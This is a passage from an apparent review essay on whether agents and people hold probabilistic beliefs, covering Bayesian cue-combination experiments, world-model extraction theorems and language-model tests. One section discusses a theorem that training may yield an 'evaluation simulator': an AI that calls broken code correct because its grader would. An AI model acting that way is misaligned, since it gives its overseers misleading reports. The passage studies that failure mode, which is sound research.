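Under both models, B succeeds 60% of the time and A 40% without the drug, so an AI with either model chooses B. With the drug, B succeeds 80% of the time and A 20% under the first model, while A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40% under the second. The AI will then choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, but we cannot tell from its record which model it has.

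Types 1 and 4 already had good blood pressure, so the models must agree about them. The models can differ about the other three types, which nobody has ever seen with good blood pressure.

Without any data, the observer can say only that the AI might expect B's success rate to exceed A's by anything from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the record still narrows this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. The range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. To rule out A, the observer would need two proportions to add up to more than 1: patients who have good blood pressure and do well on B, and patients who have good blood pressure and do badly on A. Here they are 0.4 and 0.2. Neither can be larger than the share of patients with good blood pressure, so the observer could rule out A only if the new condition already held for more than half of the old patients.

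The range narrows when we observe the AI under more varied conditions, and widens when we make weaker assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the old conditions may be slightly wrong, the range grows to between −0.55 and 0.88 in one version of the example. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its old behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

This problem is separate from the one about the two players. Bellot and colleagues use causal models to describe an agent's decisions and make no claim about its inner workings. But even an observer who knew the AI's goal and was certain it had beliefs couldn't tell from the record which of the two models it believed.

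### When the goal is unknown as well

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal is even worse off, and the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues addresses this situation. In one of their examples, developers train an AI to label code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer grades its answers. The engineer judges all the training examples correctly but would miss certain subtle bugs. Training may produce an honest agent or an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the engineer would consider most probable.

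The theorem has three main assumptions. The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but would make some under others. The agent does as well as possible under all the training conditions. And the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well. Given these assumptions, the method may produce the simulator. The proof is short, because the same policies are best for both goals throughout training, so no feedback on behaviour can favour one goal over the other. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that an agent can learn, then every agent that does as well as possible is a simulator, because honest answers lose marks wherever the evaluator is wrong. (This second result needs some extra technical assumptions.)

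So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator. A real training method might favour one kind of agent over the other. If honest answering were simpler to learn, training might usually produce honest agents, but simulating the engineer could equally turn out to be simpler. The theorem also doesn't cover feedback that depends on more than behaviour, which Friedl and colleagues suggest getting by examining the inside of the network. They assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. If the agent had very different concepts, even the definition of an honest answer would be unclear.

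A system simulating an engineer may accurately believe that a piece of code is broken and still call it correct because the engineer would. Anyone who took its answers as direct reports of its beliefs would attribute the engineer's mistakes to the system.

### Recovering a model from many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more encouraging theorem. If an agent can pursue many different goals in the same world, anyone who can see which action it chooses for each goal can work out how that world behaves.

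The world in the theorem has a finite number of states, and its rules don't change. The agent can always see which state it is in, has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other. A *world model* here is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent, with a failure rate of δ, if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

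To see how an investigator extracts the model, suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch with probability p. The investigator wants to know p and gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the hatch open at most r times in 20 pulls, or press a blue button and then have the hatch open more than r times. The robot can't affect how many of the pulls open the hatch, so all it can do is first press the button that goes with the more likely result.

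If p is 0.35, the chance of at most 6 openings is about 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is about 60%. A perfect robot therefore presses blue for every r up to 6, and red from 7 onwards. The investigator tries each r, sees the switch at 7 and estimates p as 7 / 20, or 0.35.

A less competent robot's choices give a rougher estimate. Suppose its chance of success is only guaranteed to be at least 60% of the best possible chance. When r is 6 or 7, the less likely result is still likely enough to meet this standard, so the robot may press either button. When r is 5 or 8, the less likely result has only about a 25% chance, against 75% for the other, so the robot has to choose the more likely one. The first red press comes at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.30 and 0.40.

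Richens and colleagues prove that in general the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound is loosest when p is 0.5. A perfect agent with goals up to depth 51 then yields an estimate within 0.1 of the truth, and one with goals up to depth 201 yields an estimate within 0.05. Greater depth can make up for a lack of skill. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate up to depth 201 also gives p to within 0.1. For rare events, the bound can be several times larger than p. If p is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, so an agent can be very competent without having learned how rare the event is.

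The method worked in a small experiment even though its assumptions did not hold. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed bound useless. The average error of the extracted model was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. If an agent has two levers and its only goal is to open the hatch on the next pull, it needs to know only which lever is better. It will make the same choice whether their chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a perfect agent with only such goals cannot be used to bound any single probability. Goals with many steps can provide such bounds, because the investigator can make the agent choose between two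 ranges of results and move the dividing line between them until its choice changes.

Unlike Savage's theorem, this one ensures that the extracted model is roughly true of the world, because it assumes that the agent succeeds there. Without that assumption, one can fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts completely at random, whatever the world is like. But to apply the theorem, someone has to be able to measure the agent's success. Nobody can measure success at spotting bugs that no one else can find, so the theorem doesn't get around the problem of the evaluation simulator.

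*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to worlds whose state the agent can't fully see. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would achieve half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

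### Extractable or represented?

Richens and colleagues say that a capable agent's policy encodes a model of the world, but they add that they haven't shown the agent uses that model, for example to plan.

The look-up player from the hidden-target game shows how big this gap can be. His weights are 0.8 for the sharp cue and 0.5 for the blurred one. An investigator who knows that he plays ideally can solve w = P / (P + C) for C / P, which gives 0.25 for the sharp cue and 1 for the blurred one. The investigator can then correctly infer from his policy that the blurred cue has four times the variance of the sharp one, although the player has never kept a record of either variance.

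The robot might likewise work from a list with an entry for each r from 0 to 20, with blue in the first seven places and red in the rest. The list fixes p to within about 0.05, but no entry stands for p. Changing the entry for r = 6 would change the robot's response to that goal and no other. A second robot might store p and calculate each choice from it. Changing the stored value from 0.35 to 0.6 would move its switch from 7 to 12, and would also affect its choices for any other goal that involved the lever. The process claim is true of the second robot and false of the first, although the investigator extracts the same p from both.

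A list is possible here because the proof uses only a small set of goals. An agent that was competent at every goal would need a much longer list. By Cifuentes's count, a world with 20 states and five actions has more than 10^120 goals that offer two alternatives of depth two. As with Block's conversation machine, no list could be that long, so something more compact must produce the choices. Storing p once and using it many times would be efficient, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the only way. No one can test an agent on more than a tiny fraction of those goals, so the claim that it is competent at all of them is also a guess from limited behaviour.

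Even a stored p would be knowledge of how the lever works in general, like the combiner's record of how far a cue tends to miss. It wouldn't be a posterior, which changes with the evidence on each occasion. In the original theorem the agent always sees the state of the world, so it can be unsure only about what will happen next. Cifuentes allows hidden states, but the best agent in that proof makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, ignoring everything it observes. It may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its own observations wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Neither version of the theorem shows that a capable agent must keep track of how unsure it is.

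## Near-optimal performance as evidence

A theorist who can freely choose a system's prior, likelihood and cost function can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian. An *ideal-observer comparison* removes much of that freedom. The experimenter measures or controls how noisy the evidence is, works out the best performance anyone could achieve with it, and checks how close people come. Two experiments from the early 2000s are the classic examples.

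### Sight and touch

In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002), four people judged the height of a simulated ridge by looking at it, feeling it, or both. They saw the ridge as a pattern of dots in depth, and felt it through two robotic devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb wherever its edges would have been. Each trial presented two ridges for one second each, and the observers indicated which seemed taller.

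Ernst and Banks measured precision by the *threshold*, roughly the difference in height an observer needs to pick the taller ridge 84% of the time. By touch alone, the threshold was about 8.5% of the average height of 55 mm. By sight alone, it was about 4% with a clean display and rose to about 20% as they scattered the dots in depth.

These figures are enough to predict what an ideal reasoner would do with both senses at once. If all heights are equally probable beforehand, she averages the two estimates and weights each by one over its variance. A threshold is proportional to a standard deviation, so the weight on sight should be

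touch threshold² / (sight threshold² + touch threshold²)

This comes to about 0.82 for the clean display and 0.15 for the noisiest one. The average should also be more precise than either sense alone, with thresholds of about 3.6% and 7.8%, respectively.

Ernst and Banks measured the weights people actually used by making the senses disagree slightly. Suppose a ridge is 58 mm tall to the eye and 52 mm to the fingers. Someone who gives sight a weight of 0.82 should judge it as tall as an ordinary ridge of about 57 mm, and someone who gives sight a weight of 0.15 should judge it as tall as one of about 53 mm. None of the observers noticed the conflicts. Their weights and thresholds were both close to the predictions, which Ernst and Banks had derived only from the trials with one sense.

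### Reaching with a learned prior

In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) tested whether people could also learn a new prior. Ten people reached for a target without seeing their hand, guided by a cursor that stood for the fingertip. The cursor vanished at the start of each reach, and the computer shifted it to the right by an amount that varied from trial to trial, with a mean of 1 cm and an SD of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor either stayed hidden or reappeared for a tenth of a second as a clear dot or as a cloud of dots with medium or large blur.

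After 1,000 practice trials, people pointed an average of 0.97 cm to the left of the target when they saw no flash, so they had learned the usual shift. Körding and Wolpert compared three accounts of what people did when they saw a flash. People might correct for the whole shift they saw. They might combine it with the prior, relying less on the flash when it was blurred. Or they might use a look-up policy learned from their errors at the end of each reach. The experiment showed where the cursor ended up only after a clear flash, so someone who learned this way would apply one rule regardless of blur.

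People relied on the flash less as the blur increased, as only the Bayesian account predicted. Working backwards from the responses, Körding and Wolpert estimated that the visual evidence had an SD of 0.36 cm when clear, 0.67 cm with medium blur and 0.8 cm with large blur. With a prior SD of 0.5 cm, these give cue weights of about 0.66, 0.36 and 0.28.

This test is less strict than the one with the ridges because its estimates of visual noise come from the same responses that the model is supposed to explain. Körding and Wolpert acknowledged that showing optimal performance would require a separate measure of sensory uncertainty, and they described the match as qualitative.

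In a second experiment, six new people faced a prior with two peaks, 4 cm apart. The ideal correction is then a curve instead of a straight line, and people's corrections curved in the predicted way. The fitted distance between the peaks was 4.8 cm. But to speed up learning, Körding and Wolpert showed people their final position after every reach, and every flash had the same blur. Someone could therefore have learned the curve from the errors they saw, without any record of two peaks.

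### Why the matches looked like evidence of inner probabilities

Körding and Wolpert concluded that people internally represent both the distribution of shifts and their own sensory uncertainty, because a brain could not follow a Bayesian strategy without both. Many researchers reasoned similarly about combining cues. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* describes weighting cues by their reliability as a hallmark of Bayesian observers, and lists experiments that found it when subjects combined sight with touch, sight with hearing, or two visual cues to depth or slant.

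Ernst and Banks varied the visual noise at random from trial to trial, so observers had to set the weight during the second they encountered the ridge. Something in the nervous system must therefore have varied with the quality of the evidence. Observers got no feedback during the experiment, so they couldn't have learned a separate weight for each noise level by trial and error in the laboratory.

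The participants might have learned the weights earlier, though, since people spend years handling objects that they can see well or badly, and they often find out when they have misjudged one. The results also fit a rule of thumb that relies less on evidence that looks poor, like the rule for correcting readings of a car's speed.

### Near-optimal performance by other means

Maloney and Mamassian called matching ideal performance a weak test because they had constructed a way of combining cues that performs almost optimally without working like Bayesian decision theory.

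The arithmetic of averaging helps explain why such processes are possible. If two unbiased cues have independent errors with variances A and B, giving the first a weight of w produces an average with variance

w²A + (1 − w)²B = AB / (A + B) + (A + B)(w − w*)²

where w* is the ideal weight, B / (A + B). The first term is the best possible variance, and the second is the cost of using the wrong weight. With variances of 1 and 4, the ideal weight is 0.8 and the best variance is 0.8. A weight of 0.7 or 0.9 raises the variance only to 0.85, which makes the SD about 3% larger. A process can set its weights carelessly and still perform very well.

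A system can perform near-optimally even if it ignores one of the cues. In the ridge experiment, someone who used only the better sense would have had a threshold of 4% with the clean display, against an ideal of 3.6%, and 8.5% with the noisiest one, against 7.8%. The difference is greatest when the senses are equally precise, when using only one makes the threshold 41% higher than the ideal. Ernst and Banks measured the weights as well as the thresholds, and the weights are more informative because someone who used only one sense would have a weight of 0 or 1.

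Ernst and Banks themselves suggested a way for the brain to get the right weights without calculating any variances. In their proposal, there is a set of neurons for vision and another for touch, and each neuron responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity among the visual neurons, and a noisy view produces a broader one. If the brain multiplies the two patterns point by point, the product peaks closer to the peak of the sharper pattern.

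This mechanism does not obviously count against the process claim. Bayes' rule requires multiplying the two likelihoods when all heights are equally probable beforehand and the errors are independent, and the spread of activity could be the brain's record of its uncertainty. We would have to know what the spread represents to decide whether the mechanism counts against the claim.

Visual search provides a clearer case. In Zhang and Geisler's *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* (2025), people searched briefly shown displays for a target that could be in any of several locations, without moving their eyes. They did slightly better than the Bayesian optimum, although they were surprisingly insensitive near the centre of their gaze. Nobody can beat a true optimum, but this one assumed that the information from different locations was statistically independent, and Zhang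 and Geisler's explanation included correlations in neural activity. The most important factor in their explanation was that simple, fixed decision rules come close to the best possible performance. They thought it implausible that the brain carries out the optimal calculation.

Some search tasks also fail to distinguish the Bayesian rule from alternatives. In one example, people look for a vertical line among distractors that all tilt five degrees clockwise. According to *Do People Take Stimulus Correlations into Account in Visual Search?*, a Bayesian rule describes human performance well in such tasks, but so does a rule that uses only the largest of the responses to individual items. Bayesian models have also done well when the distractors differ from one another.

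### Priors chosen after the fact

Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) criticized Bayesian psychology more broadly. According to Lippl and colleagues' summary, they objected that theorists can choose suitable priors so freely that nothing could prove them wrong. Bowers and Davis called the resulting theories "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features.

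One reply is to require the prior to match the true distribution. The two classic experiments meet this standard fairly well, because Körding and Wolpert set the prior themselves and Ernst and Banks needed only measured variances. Defenders also point out that a theorist can write an optimal model before collecting data and use quantities estimated in one task to predict behaviour in another.

These replies work for the as-if claim. If the prior and the noise are fixed in advance, a Bayesian model makes predictions that can fail, and some have. *Testing the Bayesian brain hypothesis in visual perception*, a doctoral thesis, describes three experiments that specified the priors and costs and varied the reliability of the evidence over four levels. None supported the ideal observer model. In two experiments on judging locations, the best model was *posterior matching*, in which people choose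 each response with a probability proportional to its posterior probability. In the third, on judging the number of items, a non-Bayesian model did best.

The replies support the process claim less, because the look-up player also matches the ideal with the true prior. It is also not always clear which prior is the true one. Lippl and colleagues note that optimality is hard to define outside a particular experiment. Someone judging the speed of an approaching car could reasonably base a prior on the speeds of all cars, of cars on that road, or of cars on that road in the rain.

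### Suboptimal but still probabilistic

Poor performance doesn't show that a system lacks beliefs, either. Suppose a player in the hidden-target game has exactly the right posterior but uses posterior matching, choosing each response at random from the posterior. After a sharp cue, the posterior variance is 0.8 and the random choice adds another 0.8, so her average squared error is 1.6. A player who ignored the prior and always pointed at the cue would have an average squared error of only 1.

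A false belief can similarly lower performance even when someone acts well on it, as it did for the combiner who underestimated the scatter of the targets. Lippl and colleagues give a real example from signal detection, where people deciding whether a faint signal is present often depart from the optimal strategy, perhaps because they misjudge how often signals occur. A person who starts from a mistaken frequency can still combine it with the evidence by Bayes' rule, but anyone who equates being probabilistic with being optimal would have to conclude that this person is using a heuristic.

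Information can also get lost between perception and choice. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments in which people chose among several options. Their models implied that most of the information in the sensory representation never reached the decision stage. A brain like this might represent uncertainty in detail at an early stage and still make poor choices, so an overall performance score is weak evidence about what each stage represents.

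*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* argues that researchers should stop focusing on whether behaviour is optimal and instead test detailed models of observers across a wide range of tasks. This would make better use of people's mistakes, because two observers with equal scores may make different errors, and the pattern of those errors can rule out some explanations that their total scores cannot.

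### Matching people's confidence

The experiments on ridges and reaching inferred uncertainty from people's choices. A more direct approach is to ask people how sure they are and compare that with how sure they should be. Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott did this for hearing in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025). Listeners indicated where a sound came from and then bet between one and five cents on their answer.

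For natural sounds in a room, nobody can work out the ideal posterior by hand, so Govindarajan and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. The network's output describes a probability distribution over locations. In a simplified version with a single bell curve, the network gives a best estimate and a variance v, and training minimizes

½ log v + (error)² / 2v

A small variance v greatly increases the loss from large errors, but an unnecessarily large v increases the loss too. For sounds that the network can't tell apart, the average loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error. The network therefore learns how uncertain to be from the correct locations alone, without any labels for uncertainty.

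In an experiment with tones and bursts of noise, the network's confidence correlated with human bets at 0.94 across conditions. In another, where listeners judged whether a sound came from in front or behind, the correlation was 0.95. Govindarajan and colleagues also used the network to pick 20 natural sounds from a set of 160, 10 whose locations it estimated with high uncertainty and 10 with low uncertainty. New listeners bet less on the high-uncertainty sounds. A similar network for pitch reproduced most of the pattern in people's bets about which of two tones was higher.

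They compared the location network with an ordinary classifier that had almost the same design but a training method that encourages overconfidence. The location network matched human accuracy slightly better than the classifier did (correlations of 0.89 and 0.84), and the gap was wider for the confidence people showed in their bets (0.90 and 0.81). The classifier's 0.81 is still high, so a network can correlate fairly strongly with human bets without being trained to represent uncertainty correctly.

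These results strongly support the as-if claim that people's confidence varies from sound to sound much as an ideal reasoner's would. They don't show that people are as confident overall as an ideal reasoner would be. Govindarajan and colleagues converted the network's uncertainty into bets by ranking it within each experiment, so a network twice as uncertain about every sound would have placed the same bets.

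The evidence for the process claim is weaker. The network outputs a distribution because its designers built it to do so, and listeners might produce similar bets in another way. The look-up player, for example, could also keep a running average of his squared misses for each of the two kinds of cue. These averages would settle at 0.8 and 2, the ideal posterior variances, so he could bet less after a blurred cue without any record of the prior or the likelihood. Listeners might likewise have learned over a lifetime that beeps are hard to locate.

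Two further experiments show that listeners' bets didn't just reflect how spread out a sound seemed. In one, listeners bet more on the location of noise than on that of a pure tone, even though the noise could come from several neighbouring loudspeakers and the tone always came from one. In the other, a separate group judged how wide the same sounds seemed, and found the noise from several loudspeakers wider than the tone.

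### Language models on the same kind of task

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine language models tasks modelled on this research. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick, are now more than a year old. Three of the tasks were to estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The models received each problem as text, as an image, or as both, so Ma and colleagues could compare their answers when given both with an ideal weighted average of their answers when given each alone.

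High accuracy did not guarantee that a model combined text and images well. On the path task, GPT-5 Mini was compared with a baseline that always guesses the middle of the range. Its error was about 1% of the baseline's when it had only the text, and about 20% when it had only the image. If the errors were unbiased and independent, the ideal weight on the image would be about 1 in 400. But when the model had both, the image pulled its answers away from the nearly perfect ones it gave from text alone. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the ideal weighted average. This is possible because that average is only the best *linear* way to combine the two answers, and the model may have combined them nonlinearly.

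Ma and colleagues also tested whether the models used a prior. Many models' estimates leaned towards the middle of the range, as human estimates do. But in a single condition, a Bayesian observer with a fixed prior and a rule of thumb that pulls every answer towards some anchor both produce a straight line. The researchers therefore changed the conditions in five ways and checked whether each change made the models rely more on the prior, as it should for a Bayesian.

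The more accurate models generally did better on this test. GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, 11.9 out of 15, although it combined text and images poorly. However, the score depends only on the direction of each shift, so a tiny shift scores as much as one of the ideal size. One of the five changes was an instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer", and another told the model the range of earlier values. In both cases, a model could shift in the right direction by following instructions.

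Blurring the images gives the most useful comparison with the human experiments. When Ma and colleagues blurred the images in the line-length task, many of the models gave the image less weight, without having been told the correct answers to earlier problems. This suggests that the models' behaviour is sensitive to the quality of the evidence, although a rule that discounts blurry images would have the same effect. Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as behavioural and leave the mechanism to future work.

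## Transfer tests: change one component and withhold feedback

The combiner and the look-up player point to the same places as long as the game stays the same, so an experimenter has to change the game to tell them apart. Maloney and Mamassian proposed *transfer criteria* as a stronger test of a process claim than near-ideal performance. Someone who works out her responses from a prior, a likelihood and a cost function should be able to replace one of the three and keep using the other two. In a *transfer test*, the experimenter therefore changes one component of a learned task and examines the first responses, before feedback can teach a new policy. Maloney and Zhang describe it as a test of whether people can store the components separately and recall each one without the others.

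### A cue that neither player has seen

Both players have practised with targets that scatter with an SD of 2 cm, a sharp cue with an SD of 1 cm and a blurred cue with an SD of 2 cm. The experimenter now introduces a very blurred cue with an SD of 4 cm and stops revealing the target. Assume the players can see how blurred the new cue is, and the combiner can judge from this how far it tends to miss. The targets have a variance of 4 and the new cue has a variance of 16, so she gives the cue a weight of 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 the first time she sees it.

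The look-up player has no weight for this cue, so he will probably use 0.5, the weight for the cue that looks most like it, until someone teaches him a better one. If the new cue lands 5 cm to the right of the usual place, the combiner points 1 cm to the right and the look-up player points 2.5 cm. A weight of w gives an average squared error of (1 − w)²P + w²C, where P is the variance of the prior and C is the variance of the cue. This error is 3.2 for the combiner and 5 for the look-up player. He would do better to ignore the cue completely, which would reduce his error to 4.

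A more resourceful learner might notice that his weight on the cue fell from 0.8 to 0.5 as the cue's SD rose from 1 to 2, and continue the straight line. At an SD of 4, the line gives a weight of −0.1. An ideal reasoner would never use a negative weight, because it would mean pointing to the left of the usual place whenever the cue landed to the right of it.

Suppose the new cue had instead had an SD of 1.5 cm, between the two trained ones. The combiner's weight would be 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64, and the straight line gives 0.65. With the cue 5 cm from the usual place, the two players would point half a millimetre apart. If their pointing had a random error of half a centimetre, it would take about 1,600 trials to separate the two weights by two standard errors. At an SD of 4 cm, where the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, a handful of trials would be enough.

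Tests outside the trained range are therefore more informative than tests within it, because most smooth curves through two nearby points stay close together between the points and spread apart beyond them. The size of a straight line's error also depends on which variable the learner plots the weight against. If he used the cue's reliability (one divided by its variance) instead of its SD, the line would give the very blurred cue a weight of 0.425, which is a possible weight but still twice the ideal.

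### Why the feedback has to stop

The look-up player can learn quickly. Suppose he changes his weight w after each trial by 0.005 times x(t − wx), where x is the position of the cue and t that of the target. With the very blurred cue, each revealed target closes, on average, a tenth of the gap between his weight and the ideal one. He starts at 0.5, reaches about 0.24 after 20 trials and averages 0.26 over the first 50. An experimenter who kept revealing the target and calculated one weight for the whole block would find him almost as good as the combiner.

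Experimenters can avoid this by hiding the target during the test, but people may lose interest if they never find out how they are doing. Some experimenters show only a score, which gives much less information than the target's position. Others leave the feedback in place and look for signs that people learned from it.

### New penalties for a practised movement

The cost function is the easiest component to change, because the experimenter can simply announce new penalties. Suppose that in the hidden-target game each centimetre too far right is now penalised four times as heavily as each centimetre too far left. The best place to point is then where the target has a 20% chance of being further left. For a bell curve, that is 0.84 SDs left of the mean. The combiner's posterior has an SD of about 0.9 cm after the sharp cue and 1.4 cm after the blurred one, so she should immediately point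 0.75 cm and 1.2 cm further left, respectively. The look-up player has no basis for choosing either shift.

Maloney and Zhang review experiments from 2003 in which Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy made a change of this kind. The uncertainty was in people's own movements. People had 700 milliseconds to touch a green circle after it appeared on a touch screen, so little time that they often missed. They practised for several hundred trials with a reward for hitting the green circle. Then the experimenters added penalties for touching a red circle that partly overlapped it. In one display, green earned 2.5 cents, red cost 12.5 cents, and a touch in the overlap counted as both.

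The best place to aim depends on the size of the penalty, the distance between the circles and how much the person's touches scatter. A less steady person should aim further from the red circle than someone with a steady hand, who can aim near the middle of the green one. The experimenters used six arrangements of the circles in random order and calculated the best aim for each person in each arrangement. People's average touches came close to it, with no obvious pattern in the deviations.

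People kept winning and losing money during the test, so they could have learned from it. Trommershäuser and colleagues looked at each person's touches in order and found no trend over the first few trials and no significant correlation between one trial and the next.

Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008) compared people more directly with a simulated learner, in a version of the task where the payoff depended on when people reached the target. Arriving during one interval earned 5 points, and arriving during another lost 15. The simulated learner shifted its planned arrival time after each mistake, three times as far after a penalty as after a miss on the other side, and took smaller steps as it approached the best time. Its average arrival time ended up about right, but its successive reaches were correlated, and in 17 of 20 cases its timing was more variable than in training. People's timing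 was as variable as in training and showed no such correlation.

These results are good evidence that people have some record of how much their movements vary and can use it with penalties they have not practised. People did worse in similar tests with more complicated payoffs. When a display had two penalty regions with different penalties, people aimed too close to its line of symmetry. When people had to touch two targets one after the other, they spent slightly more time on the first even if the second was worth five times as much. Perhaps people carry over what they know about their own movements but have trouble working out the best plan.

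### A retrained assumption about light

The component that changes can also be a prior. As an earlier section described, touch can retrain people's assumption about where light comes from. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, used touch to imply a 30-degree shift in the light's direction. The change in people's assumption carried over to a task they had not practised, which was to judge how light the surfaces of a folded card looked.

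The two tasks therefore seem to share a stored assumption, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they share a *prior*, which would be a set of probabilities. If the visual system stored a single direction, with no degree of confidence, and always treated the light as coming from there, retraining that direction would also affect both tasks.

The change also does not carry over to every task. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, people had similar training by sight and touch, and their judgements of shape again suggested that the assumed light had moved. Their performance in a visual search among shaded bumps and dents showed no such change. The search did show a change in another assumption, that objects tend to bulge outwards, so it could detect some effects of training. Maloney and Zhang argue that if two experiments yield different estimates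 of the same prior, there are serious grounds to question the Bayesian account. A less drastic reading is that different stages of vision rely on separate assumptions about light, and the training changed only some of them.

### A familiar cue with a new prior

Researchers can also teach people a prior and a cue separately, then test them on the combination. Sato and Kording (2014) did this in *How much to trust the senses*, using cues whose reliability depended on their colour. According to Kiryakova and colleagues, people first learned one prior with a more reliable and a less reliable cue, and saw the correct location after every trial. After 400 trials the prior became narrower or wider, and for the next 200 trials people saw only one of the two cues. Then the other cue came back, and the feedback stopped.

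People immediately gave the returning cue a different weight from the one they had given it under the old prior. Someone who had only learned a weight for each pairing of cue and prior would have had no weight for this one, and might have gone back to the old weight. People who had been told that the cue had two levels of reliability, and that the level would sometimes change, performed closest to the ideal. Sato and Kording concluded that people learn how reliable a cue is and can use that knowledge with a new prior.

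In the hidden-target game, a player could pass a test like this by using another rule. With a prior SD of 2 cm, the ideal weights are 0.8 for the sharp cue and 0.5 for the blurred one. Suppose the prior SD changes to 1 cm and the player practises only with the sharp cue, for which the ideal weight is now 0.5. The ideal weight for the blurred cue is now 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. A player who had noticed only that blurring used to lower his weight by 0.3 would subtract 0.3 from 0.5 and also get 0.2. The two rules agree here only because of these particular variances, so an experimenter could calculate the predictions of rival rules beforehand and choose variances for which they differ.

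### The octopus with widely spread tentacles

Kiryakova and colleagues tested whether people could handle a cue they had not seen in the task. In their game, a white octopus hid on one side of the screen and a black octopus on the other, and one strayed about twice as far from its usual place as the other. The eight dots marking an octopus's tentacles had an SD of 0.6% or 3% of the screen's width. Twenty-six people played three blocks of 300 trials with these cues. In the last two blocks, the researchers added clouds of dots with an SD of 6%.

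For the octopus that strayed further, an ideal player's weight should fall from about 0.85 for the 3% clouds to 0.58 for the 6% ones. People's average weight fell too little to be statistically significant (p = 0.10). They had learned something about the octopuses' habits, though. On occasional trials without dots, their guesses were centred very near the right place and spread about as widely as the octopus's actual positions.

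The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 new people, who were also told that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved around a lot. This time people gave the 6% clouds reliably less weight than the 3% clouds (p = 0.03), although still much more than they should have. The hint described the priors but not how to handle a new cue. It may have spared people from having to work out that the priors differed, or persuaded them that their past experience was worth using. With so few people, the result is suggestive at best.

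A more basic weakness of both experiments is that they showed people the true position of the octopus after every trial, including those with the new cue. People saw this cue 50 times with each octopus in each of the last two blocks. The look-up player in the earlier calculation would have been close to the ideal weight by the end of the first of these blocks. Kiryakova and colleagues acknowledge that people could have learned directly how to respond to the new cue, and that a test without feedback would be stronger. However, if people were still learning from their errors, one would expect the weights to fall between the last two blocks, and they did not reliably do so.

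### Scoring transfer against a person's own beliefs

People's weights are often far from ideal even for cues they have practised, so it is hard to decide what successful transfer would look like. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore compared each person with a prediction based on that person's own earlier behaviour. Online players tried to catch a coin thrown into a pond, using five dots that represented splashes. Beforehand, they did a separate task in which they only had to find the centre of the splashes. The researchers used the size of each person's errors in this task to estimate how noisy the cue was for that person.

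The measure is the *transfer score*:

**transfer score = (measured weight − learned weight) / (predicted weight − learned weight)**

The learned weight is the one a person settled on in training, and the measured weight is the one she uses in the new condition. The score is 1 if her weight changed as much as a Bayesian's would, given her own estimates of the variances, and 0 if it did not change.

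To find the predicted weight, the researchers first rearrange the formula w = P / (P + C) to get the prior variance that would explain the learned weight, P = Cw / (1 − w). They then put that P into the original formula with the new condition's C. Suppose a player in the hidden-target game gives the blurred cue a weight of 2/3, when the ideal is 1/2. If her own error variance for that cue is 4, she behaves as if the prior variance were 4 × (2/3) / (1/3) = 8, twice the true figure. For a new cue with an error variance of 16, her predicted weight is 8 / (8 + 16) = 1/3. If she actually gives it a weight of 1/2, her weight has fallen by 1/6 when it should have fallen by 1/3, so her transfer score is 0.5. Even if she had a perfect score, her weight of 1/3 would be well above the true ideal of 0.2.

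In the first experiment, two throwers differed in accuracy, and the splashes had either a small or a large spread. Each person had 200 practice trials with each of two pairings, such as the accurate thrower with small splashes and the inaccurate thrower with large ones. The test used one thrower with both kinds of splash, so one pairing was new, and it no longer showed the coin's position. The first group of 96 people saw their score after each successful catch, and a second group of 159 people saw only a total after every 15 trials.

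The average transfer score in the first set was 0.59 for people who had practised one pairing at a time and 0.46 for people who had practised both together. The medians in the second set were 0.52 and 0.50. In both sets the scores were reliably above 0 and below 1, so people adjusted by about half as much as they should have. This finding depends on the scoring method. Without it, Lin and colleagues found no reliable difference between the weights people gave to small and large splashes in the new pairings, though they thought wide variation between individuals might explain this.

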